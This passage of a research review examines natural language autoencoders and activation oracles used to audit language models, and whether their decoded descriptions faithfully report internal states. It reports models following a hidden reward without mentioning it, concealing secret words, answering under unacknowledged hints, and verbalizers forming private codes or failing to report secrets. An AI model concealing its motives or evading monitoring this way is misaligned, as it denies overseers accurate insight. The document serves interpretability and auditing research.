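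Fraser-Taliente and colleagues designed a second experiment to avoid the problem. They asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number between 0 and 100, but the system prompt contained a line of code that gave a reward for even numbers. The model always gave an odd number without that line, but when the line was present it almost always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward. The NLA's descriptions did mention the reward, most strongly at the bracket that closed the line of code. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in five descriptions of that activation, averaged the five differences this produced, and added the average at the bracket. Over ten repetitions of the whole procedure, this produced odd numbers more often than a random push did, and the model still answered with a number every time.

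The edit contained no instruction to write an odd number. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the description captures the model's latent belief about its situation, which comes before its choice of number. They also call the behaviour brittle. The share of even answers depends on the size of the reward, small details of the prompt and tiny numerical differences between runs. The experiment also does not seem to replicate on Anthropic's public service.

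Šekrst and Geld propose a weaker reading. The push may work like an extra line in the prompt saying that even numbers now bring a penalty. On this reading, the experiment shows that the state is causally connected to the choice. It doesn't show whether the state is a belief, a record of the task's instructions, a tendency to produce one kind of output, or something else, because all of these would respond to the push in the same way.

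The evidence supports only the weaker reading. The reconstructor is a trained copy of part of the same model, and it has just processed a text about penalties. Its output might discourage even numbers whatever the original state was. The random push rules out the possibility that any disturbance at the bracket would have the same effect, but it does not test how specific the effect is. A better control would be a push made by changing "reward" to "penalty" in a description of something unrelated, such as a football match. If that also produced odd numbers, we would learn little from the original edit about what the model had represented.

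The same method could test individual clauses. Šekrst and Geld suggest editing only the clause that describes what a state does and passing both versions through the reconstructor. If the rebuilt activation stays the same, the reconstruction score gives that clause no support, and the auditor should mark it as unverified. If it changes, the auditor can try the difference as a steering direction on the model. *VERS* (2026) describes a way to repeat such tests with little compute on Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. It builds one direction in advance from edited descriptions and adds it at paragraph boundaries, so neither half of the NLA has to run while the model writes. It also compares this direction with a difference of means computed without an NLA. Every test of an edited sentence needs such a comparison to show whether the sentence contributed anything beyond ordinary steering.

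Interventions can also test the verbalizer. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) steers a Qwen model towards each of 58 known concepts while it reads ordinary documents, and checks whether the NLA's text names the concept. The experimenters dropped a 59th concept, xylophones, because steering with its direction didn't make the model talk about xylophones. In the main version, the added vector is as long as a typical activation at the layer where it is added. Success therefore shows that the NLA can name a concept that is very strongly present, which is easier than naming one that is only faintly present.

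### States the model never reaches by itself

An intervention provides evidence about how a model normally works only if the model could plausibly have produced the altered activation. Experimenters often push activations well outside this range. To make Haiku give synonyms instead of antonyms, Lindsey and colleagues had to set the synonym features to six times their natural strength.

Even gentle changes can produce unnatural states. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a simple proof in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose all natural activations of some kind lie within a circle of radius 1, with the points (1, 0) and (0, 1) on its edge. Combining the first entry of (1, 0) with the second entry of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, about 1.41 from the centre. Grant and colleagues also measured real models and found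 that patching along a difference of means, replacing activations with SAE reconstructions, and patching learned directions all moved activations away from their natural distribution.

The movement may be harmless, since pushing an activation along a direction that later layers ignore does not change the output. Grant and colleagues are more concerned about pushes that activate a pathway the model never uses on ordinary text. The model may then give the predicted answer through the wrong mechanism, or change its behaviour in ways the experiment does not measure.

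Makelov and colleagues built a tiny network in which this happens. From an input *x* it computes three hidden values, (*x*, 0, *x*), and its output is

*y* = 0·*h*₁ + 2·*h*₂ + 1·*h*₃,

so the output always equals the input. Only *h*₃ carries the signal. The value *h*₁ has no effect on the output, and *h*₂ could affect it but is always zero. Now patch from an input of 5 into an input of 1 along a direction that combines *h*₁ and *h*₂ equally. The hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2·2 + 1 = 5. The patch has worked perfectly, although the direction does not include *h*₃. The difference in *h*₁ between the two inputs has switched on *h*₂, which the network never uses.

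Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small. The task was to complete sentences such as "When Anna and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a drink to", where the right answer is the name that occurs once. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns a direction that changes the answer in the desired way when patched. In one layer's small neural network, patching the learned direction removed 47% of the model's preference for the right name, whereas patching everything in that network made the preference 8% stronger. At least three-quarters of the dimensions there cannot affect the output, and when they removed the part of the direction that lay in those dimensions, its effect fell to 14%. A direction learned in the residual stream reversed the preference on average, and still did so after the same treatment.

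Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They applied the same check to *h*₃ in the tiny network, removing the part of that direction that cannot affect the output. Patching from 5 into 1 then gave 1.8 instead of 5, so the check rejects a direction that everyone agrees carries the signal. They also point out that the patch in GPT-2's small network changed the model's actual answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they consider a failure to find any structure. They routinely see much higher rates in their own work, such as 85%.

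Their first objection is sound as applied to the check, and Makelov and colleagues had themselves noted that the roles in the tiny network depend partly on how one chooses the axes. But it doesn't explain the GPT-2 result, where patching one direction had a large effect and patching the whole network around it had almost none. Makelov and colleagues also anticipated the objection about the low rate of changed answers. They argue that several components usually share a task, so one that shifts half of the preference is important even if it rarely changes the answer alone. Wu and colleagues would regard a confirmed case as an interesting discovery about hidden structure, but an auditor who wants to know what the model does on ordinary text still has to avoid mistaking that structure for the normal mechanism.

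In a real model, nobody knows which successful interventions work through the normal mechanism. For *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) therefore planted hidden pathways in four models of up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the models behaved as before. Liu and Chen then switched the pathways off and repeated an intervention to test whether its success had depended on them. On a task about "he" and "she", 81% to 100% of DAS's successes worked mainly through planted pathways when these produced visibly abnormal activity in single neurons. On a task about singular and plural verbs, the share was at most 7% in GPT-2 but reached 76% in Qwen2.5-7B.

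On the "he" and "she" task, two common measures of how closely an altered activation resembles natural ones did worse than guessing at catching such cases, because the successes that used planted pathways lay closer to natural activations than the genuine ones did. Liu and Chen got better results by examining later layers. They forced each later neuron to stay within the range it has in natural runs that give the same answer, and measured how much of the decision disappeared. This identified visibly abnormal pathways well (AUROC 0.82 to 1.00) but was unreliable for pathways in which each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unnatural.

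Ordinary experiments mostly passed the same test. In the four models without planted pathways, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions relied on neurons outside their natural range. The exception was a search in Qwen2.5-7B that had to avoid the directions most likely to carry the real signal. About 30% of its successes on the verb task looked suspicious. But the test would have missed nearly all the subtler pathways, so Liu and Chen limit their conclusion to pathways the test can detect.

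Given these results, it matters how a direction was found. A search that tries many directions and keeps whichever produces the desired answer will find a hidden pathway if that is the easiest way to produce it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead wrote an edit and used the direction that came out, which makes their success harder to dismiss. The size of their push is more of a concern, because "rabbit" vanished only when the push was at least half as long as the activation.

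### When nothing changes

A failed intervention is hard to interpret too. Makelov and colleagues cite work by McGrath and colleagues showing that language models have backup components, which are normally inactive and take over when an experimenter disables another part. Suppose one component adds 3 points to the score of the right answer, and a backup adds 2.5 points when the first is disabled. Disabling the first component then lowers the score by only 0.5, even though it had been adding 3. The model may also hold the same information in several places, in which case overwriting one copy changes little.

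Backup, in which later layers compensate for an intervention, can affect other tests as well. Liu and Chen restrict neurons to their natural ranges to estimate how much a decision depended on unusual activity, and they warn that such compensation may distort their estimate.

An intervention may also fail because the experimenter chose the wrong layer or token. Steering a planned rhyme on Haiku worked at only one token, and patching on Opus failed at a layer that may have been the wrong one. Before treating a null result as evidence against a description, an auditor should show that the same kind of intervention, at the same layer and token, can change the output when the model is known to use the state. Without that comparison, the auditor can't tell whether the model doesn't rely on the state or the intervention changed the wrong thing.

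### Rebuilding an activation without its behaviour

When an intervention uses a reconstructed activation, the reconstruction can be close to the correct activation and still produce the wrong behaviour. Suppose a change in the prompt shifts an activation by (4, 1), and the output depends only on the second entry. Reconstructing the shift as (4, 0) gives a squared error of 1 but recovers none of the change in behaviour. Reconstructing it as (0, 1) gives a squared error of 16 but recovers all of the change.

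Im, Oldfield and colleagues found this in two open models, Gemma-4-E4B-it and an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, in *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026). The models judged who was in the wrong in difficult ethical situations, with or without a suggestion from the user that the author of the story was to blame. Sampled answers vary too much to compare directly, so Im and colleagues ran each written response, unchanged, after both versions of the prompt and recorded how the suggestion changed the next-token probabilities at every point.

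They then trained a small network to edit the activations at a middle layer, so that the model would behave as if the suggestion had been added or removed. They scored it by

recovery = 1 − (divergence after the edit) / (divergence without the edit),

where divergence measures how far the token probabilities are from those under the other prompt. When they trained the editor to match those probabilities, it recovered 47.8% of the difference on the DeepSeek model. When they trained it to reproduce the other prompt's activations, it rebuilt them more accurately but recovered only 20.4%. On Gemma, the editor that aimed at activations could even have a negative recovery, which means that its edits left the model further from the intended behaviour than no edit at all.

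These editors are not NLAs, so the percentages don't apply to NLAs. But an NLA also trains on squared distance between activations, so its FVE doesn't show how much of the model's behaviour would stay the same if the rebuilt activation replaced the original. An auditor can measure that by making the replacement and comparing the token probabilities.

Im and colleagues also used their editor to find where the suggestion took effect. They estimated how much each token's edit contributed to the recovery, then checked these estimates by removing individual edits. The estimates correlated with the measured effects at 0.58 on Gemma and 0.68 on the DeepSeek model, compared with 0.36 and 0.53 for the size of the edit. Many of the most important edits fell on the words of the question and on spaces, line breaks and punctuation. Since these results came from an editor they had added, they then patched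 the original models' activations at those tokens and confirmed that these activations carried a substantial part of the suggestion's influence. In one example, removing that influence made Gemma more likely to say that an apology left the author feeling "guilt" than "suspicious".

When the user made the suggestion, accuracy fell from 76.2% to 72.6% on Gemma and from 72.3% to 62.5% on the DeepSeek model. A search of 500 responses from each model found only 4 from Gemma and 113 from the DeepSeek model that clearly acknowledged the suggestion's influence. An auditor who decoded or patched only the tokens where the model seems to be reasoning about the case could miss much of what influenced its answer.

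## Does a decoded sentence describe the model under study, or only its input?

Suppose a model reads "My name is Mohammad Aziz", and a verbalizer given the activations writes that the speaker comes from Pakistan. The model may have associated the name with Pakistan while processing it, or the verbalizer may have recovered the name from the activations and made the association itself. In the second case, we have learned nothing about the model. An intervention could show whether those activations affect the model's output, but not how the verbalizer arrived at "Pakistan".

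Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, call information about a model privileged if researchers can get it by inspecting the model's internal states but not from the prompt or by questioning the model. A correct sentence can draw on three sources, and only one of them is privileged:

- **The target's processing:** what the model worked out or recalled as it read the prompt.
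- **The input text:** words of the prompt that the verbalizer recovers from the activations, which researchers call text inversion.
- **The verbalizer's own knowledge:** facts and associations stored in the verbalizer's weights.

A verbalizer can also combine the sources, as when it recovers the name from the input text and guesses the country from its own knowledge.

### Answering without the activations

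Li and colleagues tested Patchscopes and Pan and colleagues' trained decoder on two open models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Ministral-8B-Instruct. They drew questions from six sets of facts, such as countries' currencies and the makers of products. For comparison, they gave each model the original text and the question, but no activations.

On Llama, the trained decoder and the text-only model both averaged 0.64, and Patchscopes averaged 0.38. On Ministral, the text-only model averaged 0.68, the decoder 0.61 and Patchscopes 0.27. The Patchscopes figures are unstable, since rerunning the Llama jobs in sequence instead of in parallel gave 0.49.

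These results show that the questions are a poor test of verbalizers, because a model can answer them without any activations. The decoder may still have used the activations, since the target and the verbalizer started as the same model and share the same factual knowledge, so a decoder that faithfully reported the target's processing would get a similar score. On Llama, the decoder scored higher than the text-only model on questions about athletes' sports (0.84 against 0.76) but lower on the origins of foods (0.45 against 0.58).

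### Recovering the prompt

Li and colleagues then tested whether a verbalizer could recover the input text from the activations. They trained models on 8.8 million web passages to reproduce a passage from its activations at layer 15 of Llama. With the activations of every token, the reconstructions were almost word for word, scoring 95 out of 100 on BLEU, a measure of overlap between texts. With only the last token's activation, the best score was 13. The phrase "after moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" came back as "after moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005", which has the same structure but names the wrong stadium.

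They then gave the reconstructed text to an ordinary copy of Llama and asked it the same six sets of questions. With text rebuilt from all the activations, Llama averaged 0.64, compared with 0.61 for the trained decoder at the same layer. With text rebuilt from a single activation, it scored about 0.3, well above Patchscopes with one attempt at the same layer (about 0.1) but below Patchscopes with many attempts per question (0.38).

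The decoder again did better on athletes, so it may be doing more than inversion. The comparison slightly favours the decoder, though, because an answer had to appear within 20 tokens and the ordinary model tends to be wordy.

Training particularly rewards activation oracles for reconstructing the input text, since most of their training examples require them to predict the words next to the position an activation came from. A partial remedy, described in *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), is to write training questions that are hard to answer from the text but plausibly answerable from the activations.

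### Facts that only one model knows

To separate the target's knowledge from the verbalizer's, Li and colleagues invented 72 people, each with a country and a favourite food, drink, sport, music genre and board game. They fine-tuned target models on biographies of these people and interviews with them. The verbalizers never saw this material. Each target then read only "My name is" and a name, and the verbalizer had to supply the person's attributes. There were three versions of the facts, with these results for Llama on the question of country:

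| Facts taught to the target | Example | Trained decoder | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Mohammad Aziz, Pakistan | 0.72 | 0.36 |
| Shuffled | Mohammad Aziz, France | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Fantasy | Gravos Brixuna, Veloria | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The decoder appears to succeed when the facts are plausible, but it fails when a name no longer hints at the answer. For the targets with shuffled facts, 94% of the decoder's answers about country matched the original, plausible facts. For example, the target had learned that Mohammad Aziz was French, but the decoder still answered "Pakistan".

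On the fantasy facts, the decoder and Patchscopes both scored zero on all six attributes. The target model had learned these facts, since its accuracy at completing sentences about the same people ranged from 50% for board games to 92% for music.

However, a model can store a fact in its weights and retrieve it only when a prompt requires it, and "My name is Gravos Brixuna" doesn't require the model to recall a favourite food. In a larger version with 200 people and at most ten possible answers per attribute, linear probes were right 18% to 38% of the time on people outside their training set. The activations therefore probably contained only a faint trace of the facts, so the verbalizers' scores of zero don't show that they missed something easy to read.

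The reverse test avoids this problem. Li and colleagues trained the verbalizer on the fantasy facts and used an ordinary Llama as the target, so the target's activations could not contain them. The verbalizer still gave the fantasy answer 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the attribute. When both models had been trained on fantasy facts, it scored 15% to 33%. Guessing among ten answers explains part of both results, but a faithful verbalizer would not have named fictional foods and sports that the target had never been trained on.

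Li and colleagues trained Ministral to read Llama's activations. Using a verbalizer from another model family might have helped to separate its knowledge from that of the model under study, but Ministral scored only 0 to 0.20 on the six original sets of questions, compared with 0.41 to 0.84 for the Llama decoder. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their training may have been inadequate. The reader in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, described earlier, worked well on other models' activations, so not all verbalizers fail in this way.

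### Controls

These experiments suggest controls for any claim based on decoded sentences. The table shows each control's expected result if a correct answer came from only one source.

| Control | Target's processing | Input text | Verbalizer's knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the text and no activation. Is the answer still right? | Perhaps | Yes | Yes |
| Use an activation from another prompt. Does the answer change? | Yes | Yes | No |
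| Keep the text and change the target's state. Does the answer change? | Yes | No | No |
| Plant a fact in the target only. Does it appear? | Yes, if active | No | No |
| Plant a fact in the verbalizer only. Does it appear? | No | No | Yes |

The result of a text-only baseline depends on which model reads the text. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* reports a test in which Qwen3-8B had to identify a blogger's age group, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's writer. With almost all of 32 phrasings of the question, Qwen was more accurate when it read a natural language autoencoder's descriptions of Qwen's activations than when it read the document. Claude Opus 4.8, given only the document, was much more accurate than Qwen was with either. The descriptions revealed information that Qwen could not report, but an auditor with a stronger model could have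 found it in the text.

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders through the Lens of Emergent Communication*, proves that this limit is general. If the transcript settles a question Z, then

I(Z; sentence) ≤ I(Z; activation) ≤ I(Z; transcript),

because the sentence comes from the activation and the activation comes from the transcript. A verbalizer can therefore add information only about the model's processing. Denamganaï tested one such question, whether a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer. A linear probe could find this in the activations of Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B, but the NLAs' descriptions never mentioned the hint, and judges who read them recovered little about its role.

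Even this information is not privileged in the strict sense. Denamganaï established the correct answers by removing the hint and rerunning the model, which requires no access to its activations. An auditor who can rerun the model should try that before relying on a verbalizer.

Substituting an activation from another prompt shows how much of a score comes from plausible guessing. Denamganaï shuffles the evidence among conversations and counts only a judge's improvement over the shuffled score. This control can't rule out text inversion, because the conversations also differ in their text. Ruling it out requires changing the target's state while keeping the text the same.

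The post *current activation oracles are hard to use* describes such a test on Qwen3-32B. The model worked on problems that were either complete or missing a necessary fact, and the experimenters found 54 phrases that fitted both versions, such as "That means we only need to". The oracle classified both versions the same way for 53 of the 54 phrases, and it never identified the missing fact. A probe on the same activations would help show whether they contained a difference that the oracle failed to report.

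The same post also contains evidence that oracles do more than invert text. Weakly steering the model towards talking like a pirate hardly changed its output, and a language model that read the output did not detect the steering, but the oracle detected it from the activations.

An even simpler control is to ask the oracle the question with neither activations nor text. On topics that Chinese models censor, such as the Tiananmen Square protests, the oracle sometimes gave more information without activations than with them. Its training had apparently weakened the censorship it inherited from Qwen, so its answers were poor evidence that the target contained information it didn't output. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* recommends this check for all future oracle evaluations.

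### One activation instead of the whole context

An NLA's verbalizer receives one activation, so it has less opportunity to reconstruct the prompt than a decoder that receives every token's activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues speculate that it is therefore also less able to make further inferences than a model asked afterwards whether a transcript was a test. That model would have the whole transcript and might combine cues that it had not combined before.

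The inversion experiment somewhat supports this argument, since a single activation yielded far less of the text. But the gist may be enough for a verbalizer to draw a conclusion that the target did not, as in the earlier example of the Irish user. If an activation conveys that an engineer who is having an affair plans to shut down an AI system, a verbalizer that is a capable language model could infer on its own that the scenario is a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also find that their NLAs sometimes quote the prompt word for word, although a description is too short to reproduce all of a long context.

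The NLA's phrasing also can't show whether a decoded sentence describes the model or only its input. The verbalizer first learned this phrasing from guesses that Claude Opus 4.5 made for the warm start. Opus was prompted to say what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of a passage, and it saw only the passage. Later training may have tied the phrasing more closely to the activations.

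### Traits planted by fine-tuning

Later verbalizers have done better on knowledge that exists only in the target. Karvonen and colleagues rebuilt the test with shuffled facts about 100 invented people. The oracles were trained only on the original models, and the facts they had to extract appeared nowhere in the prompt. Accuracy was low, but on open models it rose from about 5% without oracle training to about 14% with the full training data. On Claude Haiku 3.5 it was 35%, though there the amount of training data made no clear difference.

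Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, provide stronger evidence. They made three Taboo copies of each of four open models, one for each of the secret words "moon", "ship" and "snow". They gave all three copies the same prompts and read the activations with an NLA trained on the original model. The descriptions named a copy's own secret at 12% to 25% of token positions and another copy's secret at no more than 2.8%. The text and the verbalizer were the same for all three copies, so the difference must have come from the copies' activations.

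This answers the claim that verbalizers can only report the input or their own knowledge, but it does not show that a given sentence about another model has the same origin. These models had learned to organise whole conversations around one word, which probably leaves a much stronger trace than a passing suspicion would. The secrets were also common words that the verbalizer already knew, unlike "Veloria".

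### A verbalizer that shares the target's knowledge

If the verbalizer is a copy of the target, the two have the same knowledge, so the verbalizer is less likely to attribute to the target a fact the target never learned. But an auditor usually wants to know what the target was representing at a particular moment, and a fact in its weights may have played no part then. For an auditing game with a hidden objective, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues started their NLA from the model under investigation, so the NLA's weights contained knowledge of the secret before it received any activations. One check would be to give such an NLA activations from a model without the secret and see whether its output still mentions the secret.

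Training a verbalizer on the target's activations can also make it fail to report information they contain. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained oracles on activations from copies of Qwen3-8B that were keeping a secret word. For the copies that gave hints most readily, an oracle trained on the original model named the secret 94% of the time. Oracles trained on a copy with a different secret named it 71% of the time, and those trained on a copy with the same secret named it 35% of the time. A probe could still find the word inside the same-secret oracles, so they had received the information but did not report it.

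NLAs might have a similar weakness for a different reason. The reconstructor's last step adds a constant vector, which can supply whatever all the activations have in common. The verbalizer therefore earns little reward for describing a state that is always present, such as a permanent hidden goal. An auditor could look for such omissions by comparing the descriptions with those of an NLA trained on an earlier version of the model.

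## Does recovering the activation from a sentence show that the sentence is true?

A high FVE shows that an NLA's reconstructor can rebuild activations from their descriptions, but it does not prove that the descriptions are correct. Several groups have tested this by comparing the descriptions, claim by claim, with the text that the target model was reading. NLAs for open models had high reconstruction scores, yet most of their claims were confabulations, which means that the source text contradicted them or did not support them.

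### Identifying a state without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld explain how a description can be wrong about what an activation does in the model and still allow a good reconstruction. The reconstructor only needs enough information to identify the activation, and a description can provide that without correctly stating the activation's role.

In their example, a description opens with a clause that identifies a state by the words that activate it, such as "sorry" and "unfortunately". A second clause then gives the state a role, claiming that through it the model chooses to soften bad news. Suppose we delete the second clause, or replace it with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class. If the clause has no effect on the reconstruction, all three versions get the same score. Otherwise, the best score goes to the version whose reconstruction is closest to the original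 activation, whether or not that version is true.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the activation is (0.8, 0.6) and the reconstructor estimates (0.9, 0.4) from the identifying clause alone, a squared error of 0.05. Adding the clause about softening moves the estimate to (0.85, 0.5) and cuts the error to 0.0125. Replacing that clause with a false one, that the model is imitating a customer-service agent, might move the estimate to (0.8, 0.55) and cut the error to 0.0025. Training would then favour the false clause, though an intervention could expose the mistake.

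A clause can also be true without explaining anything. In the Dallas experiment, "the state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both refer to Texas, but only the first phrase explains how the model got from Dallas to Austin. Šekrst and Geld imagine a reconstructor that recovers only what the two phrases have in common, in which case both would get the same score.

### Do edited descriptions answer the objection?

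One reply is that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed a model's behaviour by editing descriptions. Replacing "rabbit" with "mouse" changed a rhyme, and replacing "reward" with "penalty" made odd numbers more common. The wording evidently affects the reconstructor's output, and the changes in the model's behaviour suggest that it does so in line with what the words mean.

Šekrst and Geld accept the results but deny that they support the reconstruction score. In their view, the new word picks out a different region of activation space, and the reconstructor produces an activation in that region. The experimenters used a separate method, steering the model and reading its output, to determine whether the state there plays the role the word suggests. A word that identified the same region but misdescribed it would have allowed an equally good reconstruction.

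This answer is right about what the score can establish. The edits are also a weaker test of the argument than they seem, because neither changed only a claim about a state's role. The system prompt did offer a reward for even numbers, so changing "reward" to "penalty" altered a claim about the input. A relevant edit would keep the subject fixed and change only the role, for example from "the model is deciding to soften bad news" to "the model is quoting someone else's apology".

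However, the argument does not show that characterising clauses are usually false. A model's activations may well differ between softening bad news and quoting an apology. If the verbalizer consistently uses different words for the two, the reconstructor can learn the difference, and training will then reward the verbalizer for distinguishing them. Since the warm start uses ordinary English, the words might also keep roughly their usual meanings. Reconstruction would then give some indirect support to claims about a state's role. How much support it gives is an empirical question, which researchers have so far studied only for claims about the input.

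### A score that ignores what words mean

Denamganaï proves a more general version of the point. Let V be the verbalizer and R the reconstructor, and let σ be any rule that rewrites each possible text as a different one without merging any two. Suppose the verbalizer applies σ to everything it writes and the reconstructor reverses σ before reading. The combined system is then

(R ∘ σ⁻¹) ∘ (σ ∘ V) = R ∘ V,

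where ∘ means "applied after". Every activation comes back exactly as before, so every reconstruction score stays the same. If σ swaps "reward" and "penalty", a human reader will now believe the opposite of what the original description said. No score, however high, can therefore guarantee that a reader who takes the words at face value will learn the truth.

The proof concerns what is possible, and Denamganaï notes that trained NLAs might still show a correlation between reconstruction and truth. Denamganaï tested how useful real descriptions are on about 95 conversations for each of two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B. For each conversation, a language model wrote a short true account of one aspect of it, then wrote eight false versions by changing one or two claims, such as "trademark" to "copyright". Another model had to pick out the true account using only the NLA's description.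 Its score was scaled so that 0 matched its performance with shuffled descriptions and 1 meant a perfect ranking.

Readers of the Qwen descriptions covered 58% to 74% of that distance when the alternatives were accounts of other conversations. Against the edited rivals, the judge covered only 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma, though it covered 92% to 100% when it read the conversation itself. The descriptions are good for identifying a conversation but poor for distinguishing a true account of it from a similar false one, as we would expect from Šekrst and Geld's argument.

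### How often the claims are false

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary documents. They had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract the checkable claims from each description, sort them by how specific they were, and check them against the document. For a text about Korean historical records, a theme might be that the passage concerns the Joseon dynasty, an entity might be a particular king, and a detail might be an alleged quotation. Haiku judged about 64% of claims about themes to be true, compared with 28% of claims about entities and 24% of claims about details. Many of the false claims were close to the truth. For example, one description named the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, which is a real chronicle of the dynasty, but the passage had not mentioned it.

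They also read the descriptions for the last ten tokens of each text and counted how often each claim from the final token had appeared earlier. Claims that recurred were more likely to be true. An auditor can use recurrence as a rough filter, but this result overlaps with the one about themes, since a passage's theme lasts longer than its details. Recurrence is also weaker confirmation than agreement among ten independent descriptions, because the activations come from the same passage and the same verbalizer produces every description, so the same mistake can appear in all ten.

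In a third test, the researchers deleted claims one at a time and measured how much the reconstruction error increased. Deleting true claims raised the error more than deleting false ones. Among the false claims, deleting those related to the text raised it more than deleting unrelated ones. Both differences were noisy, and the researchers call the reconstructor only a weak verifier of individual claims.

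Šekrst and Geld take this ordering as evidence that the reconstructor responds to closeness. If it measured truth, they argue, related and unrelated falsehoods would score equally badly. But a false claim can have a true part. Naming the wrong Joseon chronicle still conveys that the text is about Korean history, and a reconstructor that responded to the true part would produce the same ordering. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Under either, the score is some evidence for a description's theme but very little for its details.

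In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) examined the four NLAs Anthropic had released for open models. One judge split each description into claims and checked them against the source text. Another saw only the description and had to answer questions about the source, choose its true continuation from ten candidates, and predict whether the target model would answer a user, refuse, or ask for clarification.

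| Target model | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Questions about the source | True continuation chosen | Predicting the response (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 79.4% | 98.0% | 82.7% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 84.7% | 96.6% | 83.4% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.3% | 85.7% | 98.2% | 84.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.4% | 82.7% | 99.0% | 65.1% |

These descriptions are mostly false but still useful, as an example from Lek and colleagues helps show. The source text gives a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description for Qwen contains three full names, including "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". All three are wrong, but a reader can still tell that the passage reveals someone's real name, and even that the surname has a double *l*.

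The questions are also fairly easy, because many ask about general properties such as topic, tense or language. Lek and colleagues therefore added pairs of similar texts with opposite answers, like "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". Without a description, the judge could only guess between two answers. With the right description, late in training, its average log score was equivalent to giving the correct answer a probability of about 68% to 82%. The descriptions convey some specific facts, but an auditor who relied on them for these would often be wrong.

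### Flipping one claim at a time

Dingeto asked which claims the reconstruction actually depends on. The method changes a single claim to a false alternative, such as a different city, leaves the rest of the description alone, and passes both versions to the reconstructor. If *r* is the reconstruction score, scaled so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the effect of a claim is

Δ*r* = *r*(original description) − *r*(description with the claim flipped).

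Dingeto calls a claim "grounded" when Δ*r* exceeds a chosen threshold. A grounded claim in this sense affects the reconstruction but need not be true.

The released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B had an average score of 0.84 on web text. Of 1,517 specific claims in its descriptions, 2.1% were grounded at a threshold of 0.05, 4.2% at 0.02 and 1.6% at 0.10. These percentages depend heavily on the quality of the edits. One language model that Dingeto tried as an editor changed only the intended claim in 68% of cases. In the rest, it tended to rewrite too much, which made grounding look about seven times as common. Dingeto instead used an editor that succeeded 99% of the time.

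The 2% is a lower bound, because the test misses much of what the reconstructor uses. In a control with a topic that the activation was known to encode, reconstruction detected the topic only 28% of the time. Dividing 2.1% by 0.28 gives 7.5%, but this is at best a rough guide, since the control used a different procedure from the audit and tested a topic instead of specific facts. The test can also miss information that the description repeats. If a description mentions three Korean kings, flipping one of them may change little because the other two still point to Korea.

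Other edits to the whole description support this reading. Paraphrasing kept 89% of the score and replacing words with synonyms kept 83%, but masking all the content words left only 4%. The reconstructor therefore depends heavily on the content words as a whole and hardly at all on most single claims. Dingeto concludes that the score depends mainly on the gist. Linear probes on the same activations also recovered specific facts only about a third as well as the gist, so the verbalizer may often make up details because the activation doesn't clearly encode the real ones.

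Rewarding the verbalizer for grounded claims led it to raise its training score by merging and rearranging sentences, but the separate audit found no more grounded claims than before. Using an outside judge of truth to choose the best of five descriptions lowered the share of false claims only from 75% to 69%.

### Private codes

Some false claims may survive because the reconstructor has learned to use them. Dingeto looked for this in small models trained on template stories, where every fact is known. In one story, Mia is in a forest with a compass. The NLA's description puts her at a market with a mirror and scores 0.94. Flipping "market" or "mirror" lowers the score by about 0.1, whereas flipping "Mia", which is true, lowers it by 0.01. For this verbalizer and reconstructor, "market" works as a code for something in the activation unrelated to markets.

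Such codes appeared in all five runs of standard training. To confirm that they were private, Dingeto replaced the reconstructor with one that had never seen this verbalizer's output. In the parts of the story that carried codes, the share of grounded claims fell from 53–89% to 8–23%. True claims remained grounded, so the new reconstructor was not simply worse.

This is a working example of a code that paraphrase and translation cannot expose. But the sandbox models are tiny, their vocabulary is closed, and each story has only five facts. Evidence from larger NLAs is mixed. In Denamganaï's tests with edited rivals, a reconstructor from a different NLA read the Qwen descriptions as well as the Qwen NLA's own reconstructor did, which suggests that private codes were not the main problem there. But the Gemma reconstructor had an advantage with its own verbalizer's descriptions, as long as the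 true account was not paraphrased.

### Starting from falsehoods

In an experiment Denamganaï cites, Zhang and Turner changed the summaries Claude writes for the warm start to see whether reinforcement learning would correct the result. They trained every version on Qwen2.5-7B.

In the first experiment, every summary ended with an irrelevant belief, "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed". After the warm start, the verbalizer reliably added this sentence to its descriptions, but the sentence disappeared within the first 100 of about 780 training steps. In a harder version, Claude worked a love of Carthage into the summaries through metaphors, such as comparing a list to the city's merchant networks. Mentions of Carthage fell to 9% of descriptions after 100 steps and 0.6% after 200.

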